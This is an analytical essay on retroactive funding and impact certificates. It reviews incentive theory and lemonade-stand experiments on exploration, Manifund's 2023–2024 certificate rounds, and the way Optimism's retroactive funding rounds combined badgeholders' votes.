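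The player keeps 10% of the gold and pays 0.25 nuggets for each attempt on the first mountain or 0.75 on the second. If the share covers both rounds, the cautious plan is worth 9.5 nuggets to the player and exploring about 9.1, so the player ignores the second mountain. If it covers only the second round, exploring is worth about 5.6 and the cautious plan 4.5, because a first-round failure no longer reduces the player's pay and what the player learns from it increases the second-round pay. The employer would have to offer 27% of the gold from both rounds to get the same exploration. When Ederer and Manso had 30 people play under each scheme, 9 started on the second mountain when they got a share of both rounds, and 24 did when they got a share of only the second.

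In Manso's general solution, too, the employer pays nothing for an early success, since the familiar method is the easiest way to get one, and rewards success in the second period. For very risky exploration, paying for an early failure can even make sense, because it may be better evidence than two successes that the worker tried the new method. A worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. These results don't depend on risk aversion, because Manso's worker cares only about average pay.

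The employer also has to promise these payments in advance. A series of short contracts costs more, and in some cases can't motivate the worker to explore at all. The worker also needs feedback after the first period to know whether to continue with the new method.

Retroactive funding rewards long-run success. It pays for the final result no matter how many attempts failed along the way, and a funder that waits long enough won't pay for early promise that comes to nothing. But it provides no tolerance for early failure unless the researcher also has an investor or a salary. In Manso's model, pay never falls below zero, and the basic contract lets everyone reach the second period. Mara is living on her savings, so she loses money every month she works, and if her first attempt fails she may have to take another job before she can use what she learned. She may also get no feedback until the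 funder decides.

### The lemonade stand

Ederer and Manso's main experiment used a more realistic business task. Each of the 379 laboratory participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, its price and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy for selling in the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so a player who moved there would often earn less at first.

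The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage of 50 francs per period, with 100 francs worth a dollar. A second received half of all its profits, and a third received half of its profits from the last ten periods only. Two more groups had the third group's contract, but their game ended after ten periods if they had earned less than 800 francs in profit. In one of these two groups, people whose game ended early got 250 francs as compensation, which the researchers called a golden parachute.

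| Pay scheme | People | Choices of a new location, periods 1–10 | People at the school in the final period | Best profit in one period (average, francs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% | 128 |
| Share of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% | 117 |
| Share of late profits | 47 | 82% | over 80% | 145 |
| Share of late profits, with early termination | 71 | 47% | 45% | 126 |
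| The same, with a golden parachute | 78 | 59% | 65% | 134 |

The last two columns leave out people whose game ended early. Over all 20 periods, people with a share of late profits averaged 111 francs of profit per period while receiving the least pay on average. Profit averaged 102 francs for people on the fixed wage and 96 for those with a share of all profits. Among those with a share of all profits, the more risk-averse explored less and were less likely to find the school. Ederer and Manso advise caution about this result because they could assign people's contracts but not their attitudes to risk.

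The third group's contract resembles retroactive funding in that people worked for ten periods without pay and then received a share of the results. But anyone whose exploration failed could go back to the business district and earn a normal income for the second half. Participants had also received $10 for turning up, and the session lasted about an hour, so working without pay didn't put anyone's rent at risk.

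The termination group was closer to the position of a researcher with limited savings. Its members could pass the 800-franc threshold without exploring, much as a safe project might cover a researcher's rent, and they explored about as little as the people with a share of all profits. The golden parachute helped, but the evidence for it is weaker. Its advantage in finding the school is no longer statistically significant when the comparison uses everyone's location after ten periods, including people whose games were about to end.

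Huang, Jiang and Li (2025) registered a larger repeat of the lemonade experiment, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. In March 2026 the registry still listed it as ongoing, with no results.

### Scientists with secure funding

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives biomedical scientists unusually long and flexible support. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of the institute's investigators with those of similar scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. The Howard Hughes investigators produced more papers that were highly cited and more that had little impact, and they were more likely to change the direction of their research. One would expect more hits and more failures from people taking larger risks, whereas better scientists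 doing ordinary work should have had more hits and fewer failures.

The comparison is limited because the institute chose its investigators, and it may have picked people who were already about to do bold work, even if their earlier records didn't show it. Its grants were also larger, longer and less restrictive. Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that this makes it hard to know which feature mattered or whether the result applies to other scientists. The institute also pays in advance, so the comparison is evidence for secure funding, whether or not a reward follows.

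To separate the effects of a grant's size and length, Myers and Tham varied both at random in a hypothetical grant and asked a nationally representative sample of American professors how it would change their research. Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Realistic changes of 15–30% in a grant's size or length changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Professors may behave differently with a real grant. But if longer grants encourage risk only among people with permanent jobs, a distant reward seems unlikely to make most people with no job at all bolder.

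Tenure appears to have a similar effect to secure funding. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that professors' papers tend to become more novel after tenure, but a smaller share of them are hits. Professors are also older by then, which may explain part of the change.

### Who can afford to wait?

Myers and Tham conclude that grant design matters more because it affects who applies than because it changes what researchers do once funded. Retroactive funding without investors would probably narrow the pool of applicants even more, since only people who can cover their own costs until their work is judged can take part.

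An established laboratory is in the best position to carry the risk, because its staff already have salaries and it can run many projects at once. If it runs twenty independent projects that each have a 10% chance of success, it has an 88% chance of at least one success, compared with 10% for a person with a single such project. However, prospective grants from outside funders usually pay those salaries, so retroactive money works as a bonus on top of grants, and the head of the lab still has to justify an unpopular project to those funders.

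People with savings can fund their own research without anyone's approval. This is valuable for contrarian research, but wealth is a poor guide to whether an idea is good. Students have low costs, and some have stipends that continue if a project fails, but they need publications to get their next job, and a supervisor may be as hard to persuade as a grant committee. Independent researchers with rent to pay and no grant are the least able to carry the risk, and researchers whose ideas most funders have rejected are particularly likely to be in this position.

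### What selling certificates changes

Mara's original deal resembles Manso's contract. She sold half her certificates to cover her costs and kept the rest, so the investor tolerates failure and the retroactive funder rewards success. But if she can't find a buyer until she has early results, she carries the most dangerous part of the risk herself.

Suppose an investor with many other projects cares only about average returns and agrees with Mara that the odd idea has a 10% chance of earning $800,000. The investor would break even on average by paying $80,000 for all the certificates. At any price above $68,400, Mara would rather sell the certificates and pursue the odd idea than fund the safe project from her savings. They can therefore agree on a price between $68,400 and $80,000, and Mara does the bolder work.

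If the investor puts the chance at 8%, they will offer at most $64,000, and Mara goes back to the safe project. No partial sale at that price would change her mind.

A researcher can remove her risk by selling her impact certificate, but her choice of research then depends on someone else's estimate, as it did when she applied for a grant, although she needs only one sympathetic buyer.

If Mara sells every certificate, she no longer gains financially from success, so a sensible investor will want her to keep some. An investor might also pay in instalments and stop after a disappointing start. This limits the investor's losses but recreates the threat that discouraged exploration at the lemonade stand. A promise of a few months' pay if the investor pulls out would work like the golden parachute.

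Even progress reports might make some researchers cautious. *Nudging innovation* (Matthewes, Nassar and Zihlmann, 2021) used the lemonade task, paid everyone a share of all profits, and asked some people to report regularly on their profits or their strategy. Risk-averse people who had to write either kind of report explored less, even though nobody else saw the reports during the game and they didn't affect pay. This result is tentative because the study stopped at 90 people, under a preset rule, when the main effects proved small.

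### Seed money and a later bonus

A funder could respond to these problems by providing both seed money to live on and a bonus if the work succeeds. Manso's theory and the lemonade experiment both favour this kind of combination. A bonus also gives researchers with a secure income more reason to work hard. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) points out that incentives to work hard conflict with incentives to take risks, because a failed project may mean that the researcher was bold or merely didn't try. In the lemonade experiment, people on a fixed wage spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision, compared with 31 seconds for those with a share of late profits.

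Seed money alone may not be enough to change what someone works on. If a foundation gave Mara $60,000 whichever project she chose, the reward needed to tempt her away from the safe one would fall from $3.6 million to about $1.8 million. It would still be large because the retroactive funder in her example also pays well for safe successes. If the funder paid only for bold ones, a much smaller reward would be enough. But it would then have to decide, after the work had succeeded, whether the work had really been risky, a difficulty that *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* raises.

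A more basic obstacle for rejected ideas is that somebody still has to approve the seed money. Suppose a foundation believes that another of Mara's projects has a 5% chance of producing something worth $800,000. It values the project at $40,000 and refuses a $50,000 grant. Adding a $200,000 bonus for success raises the expected cost to $60,000, so the foundation has even less reason to agree.

A smaller seed grant could make the project acceptable to the foundation. If it offers $30,000 in advance and $150,000 for success, it expects to spend $37,500, which is less than the $40,000 it thinks the project is worth. Mara has to cover the remaining $20,000 of her costs. If she believes she has a 20% chance of success, the bonus is worth $30,000 to her on average, which is more than she puts in. But with the same square-root utility as before, she would accept the offer if she had $100,000 in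 savings and refuse it if she had $30,000. The foundation can afford to back an idea it doubts only because Mara takes on part of the risk, and she will do that only if she has enough savings.

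## What happened when impact certificates were sold on Manifund?

Manifund ran five rounds of impact certificates in 2023 and 2024. As a group, those who invested in the first round lost money, and the later rounds struggled to attract investors. The largest round financed 12 projects that had missed out on a grant, but there is no public record of a retroactive funder paying for their certificates.

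According to Manifund's review of 2023, only about $45,000 of the $2.06 million it sent to projects that year went through impact certificates. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million, nearly all of it as ordinary grants, so the certificate rounds offer little direct evidence about alignment research.

### The forecasting mini-grants of 2023

Scott Alexander limited his trial round to forecasting because he felt able to judge it, and promised to spend at least $20,000 on the results. An anonymous donor offered another $20,000, which Alexander said he would accept only if there were enough good projects. Under the rules on Astral Codex Ten, accredited investors would bid for certificates in March 2023 and could trade them with each other until September. Judges would then value the projects, and Alexander would pay whoever held the certificates.

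Investors funded 18 projects. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander, each priced every project, and Alexander offered to buy all of a project's certificates at the median price. He reported on Astral Codex Ten that 17 of the 18 projects lost money for their investors. He and Austin Chen, who runs Manifund, thought some of the unprofitable projects had done excellent work, so they raised their offers for two of them by a total of $10,000, which brought the number of profitable projects to three.

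In total, investors spent $33,220 on work that the judges valued at $21,125, or $31,125 after the higher offers. Manifund's review of the year counts 20 projects in the round, while its *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* counts 18, as Alexander does.

These totals overstate the investors' returns, because founders had kept some of the certificates. The founders behind the two raised offers were due $4,324 of the $31,125. That left at most about $26,800 for the investors, so together they lost at least 19%.

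Chen pointed out in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that one unusual investment distorted the figures. A relative of the founder supplied $7,400 of the $8,000 invested in the best-funded project, which Chen thought was more like a founder keeping shares than an outsider judging the project good. Without that money, investors spent about $26,000. This is a fair defence of the investors' judgement but a weaker defence of the round as a whole, because the $7,400 still went into work that the judges hadn't wanted.

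Alexander wasn't sure how to interpret the totals. He considered the market inefficient, but he would have felt ripped off if he had paid investors much more than they had put in. Investors need to profit on average to cover their time and risk, and a funder who keeps total payments close to total investment doesn't offer them that.

He gave the trial 4 out of 10. Chen suggested 6 at the time, and Manifund gave it 7 in its review of the year, mainly because the process had worked from start to finish.

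### What the judges wanted

The one clear winner was a course of workshops on rationality and effective altruism that Max Morawski planned to run at the University of Maryland. He expected about ten students, and Benjamin Cosman bought the whole project for $300. Sixty students came, and the judges valued the course at $7,500, so Cosman received 25 times what he had paid. Morawski had sold every certificate and received none of the $7,500, though Alexander invited him to ask for some of his expenses.

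Alexander's estimate of the course's value, published on Astral Codex Ten, still relied on a lot of guesswork. If Morawski taught for three years and 5% of his students became committed to the movement, that would be nine people. About half would have found it anyway, leaving four. One of the four might pledge a tenth of their lifetime income and another might have a useful career, each producing perhaps $100,000 of charitable value. Alexander suggested that the course might be worth $100,000, although two such people would come to $200,000. He also noticed that this reasoning makes education look vastly better than every other type of grant. Most of the judges valued the course at between $5,000 and $10,000.

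One reader thought it close to parody that a panel of rationalists had valued talking to people about rationalism so highly without waiting for final outcomes. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that keeping sixty people in the course for a year was far better than he would have expected from the proposal, and that a quick trial couldn't wait to see how their careers turned out. Both points are reasonable, but the course had students anyone could count and judges who already believed in the cause, and a contrarian project has neither advantage.

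The best-funded project had neither advantage. It used its $8,000 to subsidise betting on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market. As investors had expected, the project did what it had promised. But they were wrong about whether the judges would value it; the judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets already there.

A reader suggested that judges could prevent such mistakes by publishing a short first impression of each project before the auction. Alexander answered that his previous full grants round had drawn about 500 proposals, and that commenting on them all would take longer than judging them in the usual way. He hoped that a real market would have so many potential buyers that investors wouldn't need to study any particular buyer. First impressions would also hurt some unpopular ideas, because they would deter investors from projects that might have changed the judges'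 minds as well as from those the judges would never want.

The entry most like academic research was a study of whether forecasters can predict the long-run effects of seven randomised experiments. David Rhys-Bernard analysed 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people and wrote a paper on the results. The judges ranked it among the five best projects, but its investors recovered only $2,000 of their $3,000. Alexander admitted he hadn't read the whole paper.

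The two projects with raised offers were a student forecasting tournament and Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet on Manifold, the play-money prediction market that Manifund grew out of. Chen had invested in Manifolio, judged it, helped pay for it and stood to benefit from it. Alexander allowed this in a test run because Chen was, on balance, giving money away. A market with large sums at stake couldn't let an investor help set the price.

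### One judge in five

Devansh Mehta's project was the closest in the round to a contrarian bet. He was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India that recorded its certificates on a blockchain. Some funders already liked the idea, and he had an Ethereum Foundation fellowship and earlier grants. But four of the five judges recommended fairly small payments. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he and Chen had found it hard enough to start a tiny market among well-off people who love strange institutions, and he doubted that Mehta could build a much more ambitious one in India.

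The fifth judge, Marcus Abramovitch, was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster. He recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median recommendation was $1,000, while the average would have been at least $10,000.

Chen thought $50,000 was crazy for design mock-ups and some supporting code, and said a working prototype or actual users would have made a better case. Abramovitch replied on Astral Codex Ten that he had tried to value the result and ignore what it cost to make, as investors do with companies. He had given many projects nothing for the same reason. He saw a 5–10% chance that Mehta's project would be worth more than $1 million. Chen found that more reasonable than saying it was certainly worth $50,000, but objected that it still depended on future impact. The judging instructions supported Abramovitch's approach, because judges were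 supposed to consider what an unfinished project's progress suggested about its eventual results.

The judges were therefore disagreeing about the future, much as a panel does when reading a proposal. Paying afterwards is supposed to avoid this problem, but six months hadn't been long enough. Alexander felt that the judges had failed Mehta and the idea of impact markets by judging him with the usual human tendency to "doubt bizarre and hyper-ambitious things".

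Alexander offered Mehta and his main investor, Carl Saldanha, a choice. They could take the $1,000, or keep the certificates until the project had gone as far as it would. If it failed, they would get nothing, and if it succeeded, Alexander would pay what he thought it was worth, up to $10,000.

The offer was generous for a round with such a small budget, but the cap made waiting a poor bet. If success earned the full $10,000, the certificate holders needed more than a 10% chance of it for waiting to be worth more than the $1,000 offer. Abramovitch had put the chance of a million-dollar outcome at 5–10%, so by his estimate that outcome added at most $1,000 to the value of waiting. Smaller successes might have added something, but the project appealed to him mostly for its small chance of a very large success, and the cap removed at least 99% of what such a success would be worth to an investor.

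### A useful project that no investor bought

The Base Rate Times displays prediction-market forecasts in the style of a newspaper. Its founder, Marcel, offered it at a valuation of $20,000 and found no investors. He built it anyway with his own money, and the organisers later valued it at $6,000. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that this valuation would have made it the second most successful project in the round.

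Investors were right to refuse Marcel's price, since anyone who paid it would have lost 70%. Alexander still counted the case as evidence against certificates. In an ordinary grant round, Marcel could have asked for the cost of building the site, up to $6,000, and the grant would have gone well. Grant applicants need to know what their work will cost, but certificate sellers also have to guess what a stranger will pay for the result, and Morawski guessed too low while Marcel guessed too high.

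Contrarian researchers are particularly likely to repeat Marcel's mistake, because they rate their own ideas more highly than almost everyone else does. As a remedy, a reader proposed on Astral Codex Ten that every founder sell 75% of the certificates and keep 25%, with an auction to set the price. One of the organisers liked the idea of a standard share, but pointed out that the auction had already set prices, with founders choosing only the minimum. The organiser added that it may not have set them well, because there were few investors and they weren't especially keen on profit.

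Marcel also raises the question of whether a founder who goes ahead without investors should be able to sell certificates at the end. When asked before the 2024 round, Alexander said on Astral Codex Ten that he would probably allow it if he trusted the founder and the original listing stated that the founder wouldn't have done the work without the hope of retroactive funding. Otherwise too many people would ask for money for things they were already doing. The condition is sensible, but going ahead after every investor has declined is some evidence that the founder didn't need the payment.

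### Essays and monthly payments

The next three rounds changed one feature or another of the original design, and none of them drew much interest from investors.

| Round | Period | What the funder offered | Result for certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting mini-grants | March–October 2023 | $20,000–$40,000 | Investors funded 18 projects and lost money overall |
| Open Philanthropy essay contest | February–September 2023 | $225,000 in prizes | Five essays had certificates, and none of them won |
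| ChinaTalk essay contest | November 2023 – early 2024 | $6,000 in prizes | No interest from investors |
| Manifold Community Fund | November 2023 – February 2024 | About $10,000 a month for three months | $16,000 paid to 12 projects |
| ACX Grants 2024 | From March 2024 | No fixed sum | Investors funded 12 projects; no record of payment |

The Open Philanthropy contest was the closest of the five to alignment research, since it asked for essays on the future of AI. Manifund hoped that entrants would sell part of any winnings in advance, exchanging an uncertain prize for a smaller guaranteed sum. The contest's organiser approved the idea too late for an official partnership, so Manifund approached the essayists itself, and most of them declined. Manifund rated the experiment 2 out of 10. It also saw a more basic problem in that investors could buy only after the author had finished writing.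 Their money could reduce the author's risk but couldn't pay for the research.

For the ChinaTalk contest, Manifund did have an official partner, a newsletter about China and technology that wanted essays making bold predictions, but this didn't help. Manifund reported in 2024 that the certificates confused entrants, that it received fewer essays than it had hoped for, and that investors showed little interest in speculating on the best ones.

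Judges for the Manifold Community Fund, which paid for projects that helped Manifold's users, valued the projects every month for three months and offered to buy certificates each time. In principle, this gives founders early feedback and lets investors recover their money sooner. The written comments were useful, but nobody accepted an offer until the last month. The judges were paying only for work already done, while the certificate holders also expected the project to achieve more, so the offers were too low. Judging was also tedious. Fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month, and the final verdicts came a month late.

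The fund also tried to encourage trading with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. In the first round, sellers had to find buyers themselves, and there was very little trading. The program increased trading, but every project ended up overpriced. One cause was that people could sell only certificates they already owned, so someone who had never invested in a project could not bet against it. Prices therefore mostly reflected the views of a project's admirers. This is another case of the winner's curse, which is a particular danger for contrarian ideas because they tend to have a few devoted admirers and many doubters.

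Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well, because investors had given the fund's best projects no money at the start. The certificates had also added work for everyone.

### Profits that investors had to give away

Alexander and Manifund complied with US securities law in 2023 by selling only to accredited investors. Chen suspected that this kept out many people with good judgement. For the 2024 round, Manifund let anyone invest but paid the proceeds in what Astral Codex Ten called special Manifund dollars, which investors could only give to charity.

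The change affected taxes as well as profits. After the first round, one reader had complained that money went roughly twice as far when donated directly to a charity as when invested in a certificate. At this reader's tax rate of about 50%, a $1,000 donation cost about $500 after tax, while a $1,000 certificate cost the full $1,000. Under the 2024 rules, buying a certificate counted as a donation to Manifund, so a $1,000 certificate would also cost a US taxpayer at that rate about $500. If the certificate doubled in value, the investor would have $2,000 to give away but would not get a second deduction.

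Buying a certificate is better than an ordinary gift to the same project for someone who planned to donate anyway, because the money may be returned and donated again. But a buyer who wants to get richer loses the full price of every certificate, so the rule made this a market for donors rather than investors. *Invest in ACX Grants projects!*, Manifund's announcement of the round, promised charitable winnings but also promoted the certificates as a way to get feedback on one's giving and learn how grantmakers think.

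Donors have less reason than profit-seekers to look for grantmakers' mistakes in fields they don't already care about, or to spend days finding out whether a favourite project will work. The rounds can't show how much difference the rule made. Even in 2023, when investors could keep the cash, few people took part, and the organisers didn't think those who did were trying very hard to make money.

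### A market for rejected proposals

The 2024 round came closest to testing certificates on work that a grantmaker had declined to fund. Alexander first chose the proposals he wanted to fund, and the rest could go on the market. Of the 317 he did not choose, about 140 qualified and had interested applicants, but only 44 had completed paperwork when the market opened in March. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* eventually listed 53 certificates.

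Twelve projects raised the minimum they needed. According to Manifund, investors put in about $50,000 at a combined valuation of about $200,000, so they bought roughly a quarter of the certificates. In the same round, Alexander directed $1.35 million in direct grants to 33 projects, an average of about $41,000 each, compared with about $4,000 for the average project on the market.

Manifund attributed part of the gap to grants being awarded first. Most of the obviously good projects already had funding, so investors were choosing among projects that looked doubtful at first sight, though Manifund thought some of them were fantastic. This is the right group to test for contrarian research, but choosing well from it takes much more skill than investing in a market that includes every project.

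Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding* lists some of the projects that reached their minimum, including the plan to turn hybrid cars into generators and a platform to help migrants start small businesses. Alexander had thought the platform was a great idea but hadn't felt qualified to assess it. Investors also paid for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* for students in Bangalore, which Alexander had declined to fund because an earlier, similar project had made people angry.

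The book project suggests a use for certificates that the theory tends to leave out: a funder who privately likes an idea but fears criticism could let somebody else fund it first. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that if an investor paid for the books and someone then produced evidence that the books had done good, he might be able to buy the certificate without looking crazy. This works only if someone can produce that evidence, and the effect of giving a student a novel is very hard to measure.

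Alexander had also been unable to fully evaluate several alignment proposals, as he said in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024). Investors could in theory have done this for him, but the AI projects known to have raised money were fairly easy for an outsider to understand. One was the first year of AI Safety Tokyo, and another came from Cameron Jones, a doctoral student in cognitive science. He asked for about $5,000 in *Run a public online Turing Test with a variety of models and prompts*, posted as camrobjones, to reopen a website where people try to tell a language model from a human in a five-minute conversation. Each game cost about 30 cents to run, and he wanted to know which models and prompts were best at deceiving people. He raised $1,999 from about a dozen shareholders at a valuation of $4,000. They had less than $200 each at stake on average, so none of them had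 much financial reason to spend even a day on research.

Halfway through the round, Manifund tried to offset a shortage of investors by giving people money to invest. It approved 24 of 26 applicants as "micro-regrantors", each with $500 to spend on certificates and the right to donate any profit. One donor, Anton Makiievskyi, paid for all of this and gave one participant an extra $5,000 after reading the participant's comments on the projects. The group allocated about $17,000, which would be a third of everything the market raised. They wrote thoughtful comments, and most enjoyed themselves.

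Manifund considered the programme a huge success, and it showed that people were willing to assess unusual projects. But it also moved the market further from the original idea, because these investors had none of their own money at risk. Some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. Most projects also needed more than $500, so each participant had to persuade others to join in, which removed some of the advantage of needing only one person to believe in a project.

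### Did anyone pay for the 2024 certificates?

The market had five potential buyers, one of which was Alexander's next grants round. Manifund planned to send them reports on every project at the end of 2024, and each buyer would then make offers.

The next grants round opened in the summer of 2025. Alexander gave people in the impact market a form for requesting payment in Astral Codex Ten's *Apply For An ACX Grant 2025* (2025), and joked that he had forgotten about them until Chen reminded him. He admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions For Future ACX Grants Rounds* that he didn't know how to judge the certificates. He had promised to apply the same standards to them as to new proposals, but now thought the promise was "meaningless/underspecified" because a finished project has a record of success that a proposal lacks.

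He considered two options. He could ask his expert evaluators what each outcome was worth, or he could disguise each finished project as a new charity and see how much they would give it. The disguise would be closer to what he had promised, but he couldn't think of a way to do it. Asking the experts was practical, but investors had bought their certificates more than a year earlier and couldn't have known that projects would be judged this way.

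Alexander had still not dealt with the certificates when the new grants were announced. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) that he would announce the outcome once there was one. Manifold's forecasting question *Which of the following ACX Grants Impact Certificates will be bought back*, due to close after all the major funds had decided, was still open in September 2025. That December, the listing for Jones's Turing test showed one offer, from Makiievskyi, for $200 of certificates at their original price. None of the five funders had made an offer.

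No public record shows any of the five judging the 2024 certificates or paying for them, though they may have paid privately or made an announcement that few people noticed. Even so, investors who expected a decision after about a year were still waiting well into the second year, and such a delay makes later promises harder to believe.

### Would a larger market work better?

Manifund lost enthusiasm for certificates as the rounds went on. At the end of 2023, it called them its most exciting project, though it was struggling to find funders willing to pay for finished work and investors skilled at choosing projects. A few months later, it wrote that it was less excited and hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. Chen judged in his retrospective, *what happened to impact markets* (2026), that small trials weren't worth the complication. He had recently proposed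 a session on the subject at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, and nobody had signed up.

Chen still believes that impact markets are the best system known for coordinating philanthropy at scale, though no trial has yet been large enough to test this. He compares impact markets with technology investing, where markets direct trillions of dollars. He also thinks that language models could now lower the cost of pricing unusual projects, and that charities could get many of the benefits of impact markets by becoming companies and selling ordinary shares.

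A bigger market would probably reduce some of these faults. The 2023 investors put an average of about $1,850 into each project, which is too little to justify much checking, but the cost of a thorough check would hardly matter for a $1 million project. More investors would also improve auction prices. Alexander called the 2023 market fake in many ways, since it had one buyer with a small budget and every certificate had to be sold after six months. A larger scheme could relax all these limits.

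The problem with Mehta's project is harder to fix with money. Judges have to forecast a project's impact unless they wait for evidence, which ties up investors' money for years. The Manifold Community Fund tried to avoid this by paying in stages, but payments that cover only completed work are too low for anyone who believes in the project. A deeper market would let impatient investors sell to patient ones, but someone would still have to hold the certificates until the evidence arrived.

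A small budget doesn't easily explain the silence over the 2024 certificates either. The five funders together gave away between $5 million and $33 million a year, and investors had put in only about $50,000. The round lacked an agreed way to value a success and a firm date for doing it. A large foundation could supply both, but it could also have done so for a small market.

That missing verdict is also the main reason the rounds show so little about contrarian work. A grantmaker first chose projects for direct grants, investors then backed 12 of the projects he had not chosen, and he and four other funders were supposed to review the results. If they had valued those 12 projects and the direct grants on the same scale, they could have seen whether investors had found good work that he had missed.

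## What kinds of work did Optimism's retroactive rounds reward?

Optimism's judges delivered verdicts, which Manifund's largest round lacked. Between 2021 and 2025, the biggest payments went mainly to infrastructure that Ethereum developers already knew when judges voted on individual projects, and mainly to heavily used applications when usage formulas set the amounts. There is little evidence that the prospect of payment changed what anyone built.

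Optimism, a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, paid for the first round from transaction profits and for later ones with its own token, OP. It reserved 859 million OP for the rounds, a fifth of the supply, according to the Optimism Foundation's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026).

### From application to payment

The third round, in late 2023, was the largest, and Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) describes it in detail. The 1,594 applicants each filled in a form explaining what they had done for Optimism, with figures and links to code or other evidence. Badgeholders rejected most of the applications, many of them spam, which left 643 for the vote.

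Over the next month, 145 badgeholders chose which projects to review and proposed an amount of OP for each. Under the principle "impact = profit" in their manual, a project should earn as much from the community as it contributes, so badgeholders were supposed to estimate each project's value and allow for what it had already earned. A formula combined the proposals and divided 30 million OP among the 501 projects that had votes from at least 17 badgeholders.

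The table summarizes the rounds. Figures missing from Optimism's own reviews come mostly from LamprosDAO's *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, a compilation by community members.

| Round | Money | How people voted | Who was paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (2021) | $1 million | 22 badgeholders voted on projects | 58 projects, with technical work at the top |
| 2 (2023) | 10 million OP | 69 badgeholders voted on projects | 195 projects, led by Protocol Guild, L2BEAT and Geth |
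| 3 (2023) | 30 million OP | 145 badgeholders voted on projects | 501 projects, led by Protocol Guild, Geth and Solidity |
| 4 (2024) | 10 million OP | Badgeholders voted on usage measures | Applications, led by Layer3, Zora and LI.FI |
| 5 (2024) | 8 million OP | Experts and non-experts each voted on one category | Core software, led by Geth, Protocol Guild and Solidity |
| 6 (2024) | 2.4 million OP | Badgeholders and randomly chosen users voted | Work on Optimism's governance |
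| Season 7 (2025) | Up to 16 million OP | Badgeholders chose between scoring formulas | Applications such as Uniswap and Aerodrome, and developer tools |

Geth is a program for running Ethereum, and Solidity is a programming language for Ethereum. Protocol Guild is a collective that shares donations among Ethereum's core developers. L2BEAT tracks networks like Optimism.

### How votes become money

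When a project has one strong supporter, the method of combining votes can matter as much as the votes. If one of five judges values a project at 50 and the other four each value it at 1, the mean is 10.8 but the median is 1. Devansh Mehta's journalism project was in much the same position among Manifund's judges.

Optimism combined votes differently in each of its first three rounds. Round 1 used quadratic voting, which adds up the square roots of the points that voters give, so points from a second voter raise a project's total more than the same number of extra points from the first. Round 2 used the mean, and Round 3 used a version of the median. The table compares the divided project above with one that all five judges value at 10.8.

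| Method | Divided project | Agreed project | Divided project's score as a share of the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 10.8 | 10.8 | 100% |
| Sum of square roots | 11.1 | 16.4 | 67% |
| Median | 1 | 10.8 | 9% |

Vitalik Buterin thought the first round had spread its money too evenly, since the top project received only three times as much as the 25th. In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, he suggested squaring each project's total, which would lower the divided project's share in the table from 67% to 45%. He thought it was an advantage that projects with only a few supporters would receive less, because those supporters might be insiders.

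They might also be the only people who understand the work. Buterin's example is ethereum.cn, a site that translates technical articles into Chinese. To tell whether it was excellent, mediocre or a scam, a judge needed to read Chinese, know the local Ethereum community and understand both the technology and the site's less technical readers. Almost none of the 22 badgeholders met all these conditions. Even with a much more varied panel, Buterin expected only one to five informed voters per project. Under quadratic voting, leaving a project blank was in effect a vote for it to receive nothing.

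Round 3 treated blank votes differently. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) describes the round's median as covering only the badgeholders who allocated OP to a project. If 17 of the 145 badgeholders proposed 100,000 OP for a project and the rest left it blank, its median would be 100,000 OP, before the formula scaled payments to fit the budget. If blanks had counted as zeros, the median would have been zero and the mean about 11,700 OP.

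This rule pays generously for work that only a minority values, as long as at least 17 badgeholders support it and the sceptics don't vote. If 18 sceptics each proposed 1 OP for a project with 17 supporters, its median would drop to 1. A participant quoted in Optimism's review noted that a project sure of its 17 votes did best to seek support only from badgeholders who loved it.

### Two studies of the voting rules

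*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calls these tiny contributions phantom votes. In its example, four voters give a project nothing and four give it 100, so the mean and the median are both 50. A fifth vote of zero lowers the mean to about 44 and the median to zero.

The study, which the Optimism Foundation partly funded, simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. In some rounds a few voters coordinated, and in others several projects got their supporters to vote for the whole group. The researchers scored each of these attacks by how much it changed the projects' shares of the money, with zero meaning no change.

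Coordinated voters did the most damage under the mean, with scores of 0.4 to 0.5, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 under the median and less than 0.02 under quadratic voting. Colluding projects scored more than 9,000 under both the mean and the median, but about 0.25 under quadratic voting.

Yu and colleagues therefore tentatively recommend quadratic voting. Its main weakness is that two voters can trade support. Suppose each has 100 points and a different favourite project. If each gives all their points to their own favourite, each project scores √100, or 10. If both split their points equally between the two projects, each project scores √50 + √50, or about 14. Yu and colleagues suggest changing the voters often, so that nobody can count on a returned favour, though they recognise that this could also remove people with useful expertise.

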